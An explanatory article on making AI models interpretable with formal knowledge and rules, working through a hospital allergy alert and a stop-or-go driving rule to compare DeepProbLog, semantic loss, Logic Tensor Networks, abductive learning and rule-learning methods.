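# Formal knowledge and reasoning rules as a way to make AI models interpretable

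## What does it mean to give a model formal knowledge and rules?

Knowledge representation and reasoning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with writing down what people know about some part of the world in a form that a program can draw conclusions from. A person can read a statement such as "amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin" and correct it if needed. Most current AI models are instead neural networks, mathematical functions with millions or even trillions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets by fitting them to examples. People call such a model a black box because nobody can read a meaning directly off its numbers. Since the 1990s, some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. They hope that a model with named concepts and written rules will be easier to understand, and perhaps also smaller and more reliable.

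### Facts, rules and conclusions

A concept is a named property that a person can recognise, such as "pedestrian present". A relation links things, as "is allergic to" links a person and a substance. A fact states that a concept or relation holds in a particular case. A rule lets a program draw a conclusion from facts, usually in the form "if these conditions hold, then this holds too". The knowledge base stores all of these.

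Suppose a hospital program holds three facts:

1. Amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin.
2. Ana is allergic to penicillin.
3. Ana has a prescription for amoxicillin.

It also holds two rules, in which the capital letters stand for any drug, substance or person:

- Rule A: if D is a kind of K, and P is allergic to K, then P must avoid D.
- Rule B: if P must avoid D, and P has a prescription for D, then alert P's doctor.

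The program looks for a way to fill in the letters so that stored facts match every condition of a rule. For rule A, it can put amoxicillin for D, penicillin for K and Ana for P, because facts 1 and 2 then satisfy both conditions. It adds a fourth fact to the knowledge base, that Ana must avoid amoxicillin. Rule B did not apply at the start because the knowledge base held nothing about what Ana must avoid. Facts 3 and 4 now satisfy it, so the program concludes that it should alert Ana's doctor. Nothing new follows, so the program stops.

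Programmers call this forward chaining. Backward chaining starts with a question, such as "Is there a reason to alert Ana's doctor?", and looks for the facts that would answer it. With either method, the program can record which facts each rule used. A doctor who thinks the alert is wrong can check that record and find the error, perhaps an out-of-date allergy entry.

A knowledge graph stores facts that link two things as points joined by labelled arrows. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) defines each arrow as a triple (h, r, t), which asserts that the head h stands in relation r to the tail t. Fact 1 becomes (amoxicillin, is a, penicillin). An ontology specifies which classes exist, which classes fall under others, and which relations the graph may contain. It also lets a program infer facts that nobody entered. For example, if the ontology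 puts penicillins under antibiotics, the program can add that amoxicillin is an antibiotic.

Richer languages make reasoning harder. No algorithm can always halt with the right answer to whether one graph follows from another if the graphs can use all the ontology features that *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) covers. Some practical reasoning programs therefore miss valid conclusions, others accept only a restricted language, and others may run forever. The two hospital rules are restricted in that they never introduce new people or drugs, so only a finite number of facts can follow and the program will always finish.

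### The stop-or-go rule

A small driving problem shows what changes when a model has to start from a camera image. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, take it from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images. The car must stop if and only if the image shows a pedestrian or a red light. In logical notation:

(pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop

The sign ∨ means "or", including the case where both hold, and ⇔ means "if and only if". The "only if" matters because a car that never moved would satisfy a rule that only specified when to stop. Two yes-or-no concepts give four possible situations, and the rule determines whether the car should stop in each.

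| Pedestrian | Red light | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | go |
| no | yes | stop |
| yes | no | stop |
| yes | yes | stop |

Engineers can train a neural network to map pixels directly to "stop" or "go" by showing it many images labelled with the right decision and adjusting its numbers until its outputs match the labels. The network may become very accurate, but no number inside it has to correspond to a pedestrian, and an engineer who wants to know why the car stopped finds only a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its behaviour is also awkward to change. Marconato and colleagues consider an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people on the road. Engineers could add that exception to a set of written rules in one line, whereas the network would need new examples and more training.

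Nobody can write the stop rule directly in terms of pixels. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) explains why concepts help. A complete table of a model's behaviour doubles in length with every yes-or-no input, so the table for a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels would have 2<sup>100</sup> rows, which is more than 10<sup>30</sup>. If a few concepts carry everything in the picture that matters for the decision, a person needs to check only the table over those concepts, which has four rows for the stop rule.

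A neurosymbolic model joins a neural network to explicit symbols and rules. Its concept extractor, a neural network, turns the image into values for "pedestrian" and "red light", and its inference layer applies the rule to those values. Anyone can read the rule's four-row table, but the network that does the hard work of recognising a pedestrian is as opaque as before.

Networks and symbols may also differ less sharply than the driving example suggests. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that trained networks, including large language models, can form symbol-like structure without anyone building it in. Even if they do, researchers have to discover that structure after training, whereas they can read the stop rule from the start.

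### Four meanings of "interpretable"

People who favour written rules usually call the resulting models interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers used the word as if everyone agreed on its meaning, when it covered several ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the term as ill-defined. Four of its meanings matter for models with rules.

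One way a model can be interpretable is for its parts to have readable names. Lipton calls this decomposability, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch in a decision tree can stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

Another is that a person can trace each step behind a single conclusion, however large the program is. The record of Ana's alert makes this possible.

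A stricter demand is that the whole model is small enough for a person to take the input and work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. Lipton denies that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable in this sense and points out that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large sets of simple rules.

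The last is that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually computed. Many explanations instead come from a separate procedure after the fact, and can be useful without showing how the model works. Lipton notes that people also give reasons for their decisions, though we don't assume that those reasons describe how the brain works.

A model can have any of these properties without the rest. A hospital program with 100,000 rules has readable names and traceable steps, but nobody could work through all of it, even if the path to any one alert is short. The output of a network with three weights and two unnamed inputs is easy to calculate by hand, but its parts mean nothing to the reader. A chatbot can give a clear reason for an answer that it reached in some other way.

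Suppose the driving model's concept extractor switches on "red light" whenever a pedestrian appears, even when no light is red. The car stops, as it should, and the trace gives "red light" as the reason. The trace is faithful to what the inference layer did but wrong about the road. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

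Barbiero and colleagues have proposed a single definition of interpretability to replace looser uses of the term. It compares two ways of getting from an input to an answer in human terms. One runs the model on the input and translates the output into human terms. The other translates the input into human terms first and lets a person work out the answer. If both always give the same answer, the model is interpretable to that person. On this view, interpretability depends on the user, and it comes in degrees because the two answers may agree for some inputs and differ for others. The definition is close to a test of whether a person can predict the model's output, which is easier to measure than whether they understand the model.

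### From expert systems to neurosymbolic models

From the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, most AI research worked with symbols and logic. Its best-known products were expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as rules. Dendral worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood with about 450 rules, and could tell a doctor which rules had led to its diagnosis. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) judge that such systems were transparent but proved brittle and hard to scale.

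Neural networks are about as old as symbolic AI, but few researchers expected much of them until about 2012, when large datasets and graphics processors made it practical to train big ones. They soon outperformed earlier methods at recognising images and speech, but they could be much less transparent. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that astonished experts. Stan and colleagues recount that David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, admitted to having "no insight" into the move until much later analysis.

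Attempts to combine neural networks with formal rules go back at least to 1994, when Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik built KBANN, a system that put if-then rules into a neural network and extracted rules from it after training. Interest grew quickly after 2020. Stan and colleagues reviewed studies from 2017 to mid-2025. Of these, 123 build hybrid models, 79 extract rules or similar descriptions from trained networks, and 71 add knowledge during training. Few of the studies tested their explanations on people, even though the field promotes its models as ones people can understand.

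Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of purely neural AI, have made the general case for the combination. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, start from the weaknesses of each side. Logic alone fails because nobody has complete knowledge of any real domain, few statements hold without exception, and images and sound contain far too much detail to write out as propositions. Against neural networks alone they bring six complaints:

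- they struggle with reasoning that builds on several parts, and with telling cause from correlation
- they need a great deal of data
- they offer no easy way to add what experts already know
- nobody can see how they reach a prediction
- they can produce outputs that break a required constraint
- they fail when conditions differ from those in training

In the driving example, a pixel network can always give some probability to "go" even when a person is in the road. Adding an inference layer that strictly enforces the stop rule makes "go" impossible once "pedestrian" is true. The layer can still output "go" if the concept extractor misses the pedestrian.

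Belle and Marcus's main examples of success are Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which tackled problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In both, a language model proposes steps and a symbolic program works out or checks what follows. These systems are good evidence that the combination can produce correct answers, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because a person can inspect the finished proof but not the network that came up with it. Belle and Marcus also cite studies from 2022 to 2025 in which language models failed at planning and multi-step procedures, but models have improved so much since then that this is now the weakest part of the argument.

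Belle and Marcus call the combination the most promising path, and perhaps the only one, but say it is no "magic bullet". They concede that a network may not conform to the knowledge it was trained on, and may learn something other than what its designers intended. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, write that the results of neural systems since 2017, especially in language and vision, have raised doubts about whether the approach can compete. Marra and colleagues see less competition between the two, since the leading language models already rely on solvers and proof checkers in both training and use.

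### Three questions about built-in knowledge

Marra and colleagues hypothesize that encoded knowledge makes a model simpler. A network that is given the rules has less to learn, so a smaller network trained on fewer examples might be enough. In the driving example, the network no longer has to learn how pedestrians and lights affect whether to stop. But it must produce a separate value for each, and the model as a whole gains a rule and a program to apply it.

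Marra and colleagues say that giving a model formal knowledge and rules typically makes its reasoning easier to inspect, under two conditions. The symbolic reasoning must stay within bounded complexity, and the symbols must have the same meaning in the network as they do for the people who wrote the rules. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models meet those conditions.

Correct knowledge can make a model more accurate, especially where examples are scarce, but Marra and colleagues warn that wrong or overly strict knowledge can reduce accuracy. A vocabulary that lacks a needed concept can also reduce it. If a cyclist crosses in front of the car, neither "pedestrian" nor "red light" is true, so the car follows the rule and goes, where a network working from pixels might have learned from its examples to stop. Stan and colleagues write that accuracy often came at the expense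 of interpretability as the field moved to neural networks, but they note that some researchers, including Cynthia Rudin, consider the trade-off a myth.

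## How does a neural network work together with written rules?

Engineers write the driving model's inference layer, but its concept extractor has to learn from example images what pedestrians and red lights look like.

Engineers mostly train these models on the final decisions alone, because having people mark every pedestrian and red light in the training images is expensive, as Marconato and colleagues point out. The network receives an image with the label "stop", but the label doesn't show whether the reason was a pedestrian or a red light. Any information about these concepts has to come from combining the label with the rule.

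Training normally uses gradient descent. A program measures the model's error, calculates how a tiny change to each of the network's numbers would alter that error, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces it. This requires an error that varies smoothly, but a rule is either true or false, and a tiny change to the network usually doesn't switch it from one to the other. Researchers get around this in several ways. DeepProbLog, a programming language, and the semantic loss, a penalty that engineers add during training, both use probabilities. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. Abductive learning works backwards from the right decision to concept values that would explain it.

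### Adding up the possibilities

In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the concept extractor assigns a probability of 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian". If the model treats the two as independent, it can multiply their probabilities to find how likely each of the four possible situations is.

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | go |
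| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | stop |
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | stop |

The last three rows lead to "stop", so its probability is 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.92. It is quicker to subtract from 1 the probability of the one situation in which the car may go: 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

The same sum works for any set of rules:

P(y | x) = Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c | x) × [c and y obey K]

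Here x is the image, y is a decision, c is one complete list of concept values, and K stands for the rules. The bracket equals 1 if the concept values and the decision obey the rules and 0 if they don't, so only the rows of the table that obey the rules count. If the rules allow several decisions, or none, for the same concept values, the model also rescales the results so that the probabilities of all decisions add up to 1.

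This result varies smoothly with the network's outputs. Suppose the correct decision is "stop". Raising the probability of "red light" by 0.01 raises the probability of "stop" by 0.008, whereas the same increase for "pedestrian" raises it by only 0.001. Training therefore mostly strengthens the concept that was already more probable, even if a pedestrian was the real reason to stop.

The figure of 0.92 assumes that red lights and pedestrians are independent, but pedestrians often cross while cars have a red light. If pedestrians appeared only when the light was red, the chance of having to stop would be 0.9. If red lights and pedestrians coincided as rarely as these probabilities allow, it would be 1. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice, not a requirement of neurosymbolic models. Engineers can write rules in which two concepts share a cause, or use a model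 that represents the dependence directly.

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) built this calculation into a programming language. It extends ProbLog, an older language in which programmers attach probabilities to facts and write if-then rules about them. DeepProbLog adds the neural predicate, a fact whose probability comes from a neural network. To answer a question, it collects the relevant rules, rewrites them as a single logical formula and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The circuit computes both the probability of the answer and the gradients for training, but it can grow very large when the rules are complicated.

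The rules can also contain unknown probabilities. In one of Manhaeve and colleagues' examples, a player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin lands heads. The program must learn what heads looks like in an image and what proportion of the balls are red from wins and losses alone. If the network gives the two coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for heads, and half the balls are red, the probability of winning is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96.

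### Learning digits from their sums

Manhaeve and colleagues also introduced a task that researchers still use to test and explain new methods. A model receives images of two handwritten digits, and the only label is their sum. Images of a 3 and a 5 come with the label 8, and no label ever identifies a single digit. The rule takes one line:

addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, M), digit(B, N), Sum is M + N.

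The sign :- means "if". In words, images A and B add up to Sum if A shows the digit M, B shows the digit N, and Sum equals M + N.

Nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.6 chance of being a 3 and a 0.4 chance of being a 5, and the second a 0.9 chance of being a 5 and a 0.1 chance of being a 3. Only two of the nine pairs are possible. A 3 followed by a 5 has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and a 5 followed by a 3 has probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The model adds these to give the sum 8 a probability of 0.58.

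Given that the sum is 8, the chance that the first image is a 3 rises from 60% to 0.54 ÷ 0.58, or about 93%. Training moves the network's estimate in that direction. Some labels are even more informative, since only two zeros add up to 0 and only two nines add up to 18.

For comparison, Manhaeve and colleagues trained an ordinary network to choose directly among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned much faster and scored higher on new images. It also did better than an improved ordinary network that processed each image separately. After a small change to the program, a DeepProbLog model trained on single digits could add three-digit numbers, which the ordinary network could not do. The model was somewhat less accurate on these longer numbers because errors on individual digits accumulate.

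Addition is an unusually favourable case because, unlike most rules about traffic or medicine, its rule has no exceptions and the ten digits are the only concepts it needs.

### The rule as a penalty

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use the same sum as part of the training error. In the driving example, a network would output the two concept probabilities and also its own decision, without any inference layer. During training, a program adds a penalty according to how badly the concept probabilities fit the correct decision:

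semantic loss = −log Σ<sub>c</sub> P(c | x) × [c and y obey K]

With independent concepts, P(c | x) is the product of p for every concept that is true in c and 1 − p for every concept that is false. If the correct decision is "stop", the sum is 0.92 and the penalty is −log 0.92, or about 0.083, using natural logarithms. If the correct decision is "go", the sum is only 0.08 and the penalty is about 2.53. The penalty reaches zero when the network puts all its probability on situations that fit the decision. The total error is then

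ordinary error + μ × semantic loss

where μ is a positive number that engineers choose to set how much the rule matters.

DeepProbLog's training error for the same image is also −log 0.92. Marconato and colleagues report that, with either method, a network trained to the optimum produces concept values that comply with the rules. The methods differ after training because the penalty no longer applies.

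Xu and colleagues derived the formula from a list of properties that such a penalty should have, and proved that only this formula and its multiples have all of them. One property is that a stricter rule never gives a smaller penalty than a looser one, so two rules with the same logical meaning always give the same penalty, even if they are written differently.

They then tested how much the penalty helps when a network's outputs have to fit together. In one experiment, a simple network had to mark the shortest route between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing. The rule required the marked connections to form a valid path. In another experiment, a network had to predict how people would rank four types of sushi, and the rule required a proper ranking, with each type in exactly one position.

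| Test result | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Valid paths | 6.99% | 69.89% |
| Paths correct in full | 5.62% | 28.51% |
| Individual connections correct | 85.91% | 83.14% |
| Valid rankings | 2.72% | 55.28% |
| Rankings correct in full | 1.01% | 13.59% |

The penalty made valid answers far more common but slightly reduced accuracy on individual connections. About three in ten paths and nearly half of the rankings still broke the rules. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult rules and simple networks, so these results show the effect of the penalty, not the best a network could do.

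### Degrees of truth

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, give each statement a number between 0 and 1 and replace the logical connectives with arithmetic. They recommend a set of formulas known as product fuzzy logic:

| Statement | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a |
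| a and b | ab |
| a or b | a + b − ab |
| if a then b | 1 − a + ab |

"Pedestrian or red light" then scores 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same as before. For two different, independent concepts, the fuzzy formula for "or" is the same as the one for probabilities.

The results differ when a concept appears twice. "Red or red" means the same as "red", so it should score 0.9, but the formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99 because it counts the two mentions as separate pieces of evidence.

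Rewordings more natural than "red or red" have the same problem. The condition "red light, or a pedestrian and no red light" is logically equivalent to "pedestrian or red light", yet it scores 0.902 instead of 0.92. An engineer who tidies up a rule without changing its meaning can therefore change what the network learns.

Xu and colleagues encountered a severe form of this when they tried to build a fuzzy penalty to compare with their own. They wanted the network to pick exactly one class for each image. One formula for this requirement scored 1 whatever the network did, and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything useful to learn from. These formulas extended a different system, Probabilistic Soft Logic, so the result does not carry over directly to Logic Tensor Networks.

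The score also depends on which fuzzy logic is used. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives an example from Łukasiewicz logic, in which "a or b" scores a + b, up to a maximum of 1, so two half-true statements joined by "or" are completely true. If "pedestrian" and "red light" both had a value of 0.5, the condition for stopping would score 1 in Łukasiewicz logic but 0.75 in product fuzzy logic.

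Logic Tensor Networks can also score general statements, such as "the stop rule holds in every image". If a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>n</sub> are the scores for n separate images, the score for all of them is

1 − (((1 − a<sub>1</sub>)<sup>p</sup> + … + (1 − a<sub>n</sub>)<sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

Engineers choose p, which must be at least 1. A larger p makes a single exception count for more. Suppose the rule scores 1 on three images and 0.2 on a fourth. With p = 1, the overall score is the average, 0.8. With p = 2, it drops to 0.6, and as p grows, it approaches 0.2, the worst score.

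Training adjusts the network so that the rules score as high as possible when the decision is set to its correct value. In the driving example, the whole stop rule scores 0.92 with the label "stop", which leaves an error of 0.08. To predict, the model takes the most probable value of each concept and chooses the decision that best satisfies the rule.

Marconato and colleagues note that using a fuzzy score can be faster than the probabilistic methods because it does not require going through every combination of concept values. However, training is more likely to get stuck on a poor solution, and the values that maximise the score do not always satisfy the original rule.

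### Working backwards from the decision

Abduction is reasoning from an outcome to something that would explain it. In abductive learning, the program compares the network's decision with the correct one, and if they differ it looks for concept values that would have led to the right answer. It does so in two steps, which *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) sets out. The program lists every set of concept values from which the rules yield the correct decision. It then selects the set closest to what the network predicted:

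ĉ = the c with the smallest d(c, c̄), such that c and y obey K

Here c̄ is the network's most probable list of concept values, and d measures how far apart two lists are, for example by counting the values that differ. The network then trains on that image with the selected list ĉ as the correct answer.

Suppose an image has the label "stop", but the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.3 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.1. Its most probable reading is that neither is present, and the rule then gives "go". Three other readings would give "stop":

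- a red light and no pedestrian, which changes one value and has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- a pedestrian and no red light, which changes one value and has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07
- both, which changes two values and has probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

Counting the changes rules out "both" but leaves the other two tied. If the program breaks the tie by probability, it selects the red light and trains the network to detect one in this image. If the image actually shows a pedestrian at a green light, the network has learned from a false label. Only one reading of each image is correct, and *Curriculum Abductive Learning* warns that the others can mislead training.

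Abductive learning has the advantage that its reasoning program can be any software that finds concept values consistent with the rules. Only the network needs gradients, which it gets by comparing its output with the revised concept values. Marra and colleagues say it is a common misconception in the field that the symbolic part must be differentiable, meaning that it must supply gradients.

*Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) analyses a version that keeps all the candidates and weights them by probability. The three candidates in the example have a total probability of 0.37. The new target for "red light" is (0.27 + 0.03) ÷ 0.37, or about 0.81, and the target for "pedestrian" is (0.07 + 0.03) ÷ 0.37, or about 0.27. Gao and Jiang show that these targets push the network's outputs in exactly the direction that reduces the semantic loss. Weighted abduction and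 the probabilistic methods are therefore much more similar than their descriptions suggest.

Gao and Jiang also found that, with the same rules and labels, training can settle on different explanations of those labels depending on whether engineers use SGD or Adam, two standard procedures for adjusting a network's numbers. The meaning that a concept acquires can therefore depend on a technical setting unrelated to the task.

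De Smet and De Raedt have proposed a single definition that covers most of these methods. For every possible assignment of values, it multiplies a logic term, which measures whether the assignment satisfies the rules, by a belief term, which is the weight the model gives that assignment, and then adds up the products. In the driving example, with the decision fixed at "stop", the logic term is 1 for three rows of the table and 0 for the other, and the belief terms are the probabilities. In fuzzy systems, the logic term can also lie between 0 and 1. De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 systems into this scheme, including DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The definition describes how a model reaches an answer but not how it learns.

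### What remains of the rule after training

For someone who wants to inspect a finished model, the main difference between the four methods is whether the rule is still there.

| Method | Use of the rule in training | Use of the rule in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | gives the probability of the correct decision | gives the probability of each decision |
| Semantic loss | penalises concept values that do not fit the decision | none |
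| Logic Tensor Networks | scores how well the concept values fit the decision | selects the decision that best fits the most probable concept values |
| Abductive learning | supplies revised concept values to learn from | derives the decision from the predicted concept values |

If the rule remains as a layer, an engineer can read it, look at its input concept values and check that the decision follows. The engineer can also change a value and run the rule again. In the original example, setting "red light" to 0 lowers the probability of "stop" from 0.92 to 0.2, so the decision depended mainly on the light.

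A model trained with the semantic loss is an ordinary network with outputs called "pedestrian", "red light" and "stop". Discarding the rule saves memory, but then nothing prevents the network from giving a high value to "red light" and a low value to "stop". Marconato and colleagues point out that even a penalty of zero on the training images may not carry over to new ones.

Marra and colleagues make the same distinction between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Engineers who use a penalty can still add a separate program that rejects or repairs any output that breaks the rule. This restores the guarantee that the final outputs follow the rule, but the rule still doesn't explain how the network reached its original decision.

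Even a rule that stays in the model does not always give a simple reason for a decision. Suppose the concept extractor gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.4 each. DeepProbLog calculates a 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 chance that at least one is present, so the car stops. But the most probable single situation is that neither is present, at 0.36, compared with 0.24 for each alone and 0.16 for both. Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning start from the most probable concept values, so with them the car would go.

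The same rule and concept values thus lead to opposite decisions. DeepProbLog's choice seems safer here, but it is harder to explain to a passenger: the car stopped because there was probably a pedestrian or a red light, although each on its own was probably absent. Such conflicts arise only when the concept extractor is uncertain, which is when people may most want an explanation.

### Three frameworks on the same tasks

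Most engineers would use an existing framework rather than program these methods themselves. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepProbLog with two other frameworks, Scallop and DomiKnowS.

Scallop's rules look much like DeepProbLog's, but Scallop can save time by keeping only the few most probable proofs of an answer. If it kept only the most probable proof in the original driving example, it would use the red light alone and give "stop" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.92.

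In DomiKnowS, programmers define a graph of concepts and relations and write the rules as constraints on it. They can choose among several training methods, including one based on the semantic loss, and can also have an optimisation program enforce the constraints at prediction time. A rule can therefore be a penalty, a layer or both.

Sinha and colleagues ran all three on digit addition and three other small tasks. One was to decide whether combinations of statements about invented people and their workplaces were true. Another was to combine properties of two lists of numbers. The last was to decide whether a simple picture contained a red shape above a blue circle. The table gives training time per example in milliseconds and total training memory in megabytes.

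| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | 5.84 ms, 740 MB | 6.50 ms, 581 MB | 37.72 ms, 574 MB |
| People and workplaces | 20.74 ms, 3,767 MB | 1.50 ms, 297 MB | 14.86 ms, 577 MB |
| Lists of numbers | 5.54 ms, 1,588 MB | 0.95 ms, 345 MB | 77.46 ms, 1,039 MB |
| Shapes | 755.13 ms, 1,346 MB | 13.17 ms, 768 MB | 81.02 ms, 1,413 MB |

Scallop trained fastest on every task except digit addition, where DeepProbLog was slightly faster. On the shapes task, DeepProbLog took about 57 times as long as Scallop. The comparison does not include accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether Scallop's shortcuts made its answers worse. Sinha and colleagues also did not test whether people found one framework's rules easier to follow than another's.

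DeepProbLog and DomiKnowS differ in what an engineer can write and check. The addition rule takes one line in DeepProbLog, but DomiKnowS needs three constraints: each image shows exactly one digit, each pair has exactly one sum, and the sum matches the digits. But DomiKnowS lets engineers train each concept on its own labels where they have them. DeepProbLog applies a single measure of error to the final answer, and in the task about people and workplaces it could not learn from the two combined statements separately.

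### Where the explanation stops

In all three frameworks, people can read the model only from the concept values onward. They can follow how 0.9 and 0.2 became 0.92, but not why the network gave "red light" a value of 0.9. Because such an explanation is faithful only to the symbolic step, Marra and colleagues suggest adding methods for studying the network itself, such as tracing which internal computations lead to a particular output.

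How much this matters depends on which part of a task is difficult. In digit addition, the readable part of the model adds two numbers, which needs no explanation, while the hard part, reading handwriting, stays hidden. By contrast, the hospital program that raised an alert about Ana's prescription starts with facts in a database, so the record of rules covers every step from the allergy entry to the alert. Driving is closer to digit addition, since the rule is short and most of the work is recognising what is on the road.

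## Where do the rules come from when no expert writes them?

People know when a car must stop and how to add two digits, so engineers could write each rule in one line. In many other fields, experts can't say exactly how they decide, or nobody knows the rule. In those cases, a program can learn rules from examples, researchers can extract them from a network that already does the task, or a language model can propose rules for another program to test.

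### Learning rules from examples

Suppose engineers have a log of eight driving decisions with the concept values already filled in, but no stop rule.

| Image | Pedestrian | Red light | Rain | Dark | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no | stop |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | stop |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | stop |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no | stop |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | go |
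| 6 | no | no | yes | no | go |
| 7 | no | no | no | yes | go |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes | stop |

In image 8 the driver stopped for a cyclist, but the log has no column for cyclists.

A decision list is a series of rules in a fixed order, and the first rule whose conditions hold gives the answer. To keep the example small, every rule here ends in "stop", and the list closes with "otherwise, go". The program gives each possible list a cost:

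cost = number of wrong decisions + 0.6 × number of conditions

Without any rules, the car always goes. That is wrong for five images, so the cost is 5. The program then tries each concept as a first rule.

| First rule | Wrong decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| if pedestrian, stop | 2 | 2.6 |
| if red light, stop | 3 | 3.6 |
| if rain, stop | 4 | 4.6 |
| if dark, stop | 4 | 4.6 |

The program keeps the pedestrian rule and looks for a second one. Adding "if red light, stop" corrects image 4 and lowers the total to 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, leaving only image 8 wrong. The rule "if rain and dark, stop" would correct image 8, but the list would then have four conditions and the total would rise to 2.4. The program therefore leaves that rule out and uses the first two as its stop rule.

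With a penalty of 0.4 per condition, the same extra rule would lower the cost from 1.8 to 1.6, so the car would stop whenever it rained in the dark. Whether a coincidence becomes a rule therefore depends on the penalty the engineers choose.

This program is greedy, meaning that it picks the best rule at each step and never revises earlier choices. It can miss a better list when two conditions help only in combination. Programs that build optimal sparse trees instead look for the decision tree with the lowest overall cost. They don't have to examine every tree, because they can prove that many have a higher cost than one already found. In the driving example, any list with four or more conditions has a cost of at least 2.4, so a program that has found a list with a cost of 2.2 can skip all of them.

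A table of yes-or-no columns can't express the hospital rule, which connects a patient to a drug through the drug's family. Inductive logic programming learns such rules. In *ALBI*, Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) define the task as taking background facts, positive examples and negative examples, and finding rules that, together with the facts, yield every positive example and no negative one.

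Their point of comparison is Popper, a system from 2021 that learns from its own failed attempts. Suppose the background facts are that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin and that Ana is allergic to penicillin. Ana must avoid amoxicillin, but Ben, who has no allergies, need not. Popper might try three rules:

- Every patient must avoid D if D is a kind of K. This wrongly includes Ben, so it is too general, and Popper discards it along with all rules that are more general still.
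- P must avoid D if P is allergic to D. This misses Ana, whose record mentions penicillin and not amoxicillin. It is too specific, so Popper also discards every version with further conditions.
- P must avoid D if D is a kind of K and P is allergic to K. This gets both patients right.

Each failure removes many candidates at once, but the number of possible rules still grows explosively as the background knowledge becomes more complex.

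Neural rule learners search by gradient descent instead. In RL-Net, each unit of the network stands for one rule, and its weight for each input is 1 if the condition must hold, −1 if it must not hold, and 0 if it doesn't matter. The unit computes

y = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> − (number of weights equal to 1) + 1

and the rule applies when y = 1. For "pedestrian and no rain", the weights are 1 and −1. A pedestrian in dry weather gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the rule applies. A pedestrian in the rain gives 0, and so does an empty dry road. During training, smooth approximations stand in for the whole-number weights, and a penalty pushes as many of them as possible to 0.

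Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Rules from Neural Networks*, trained RL-Net to recognise five hand gestures from radar signals. The original version needed about 240 conditions on average. They steadied training with an extra step and favoured shorter rule lists when choosing the final network, which cut the average to about 56 and improved the predictions. Training still tended to delete the early rules and keep long ones near the end of the list, where a reader also has to check that no earlier rule applies.

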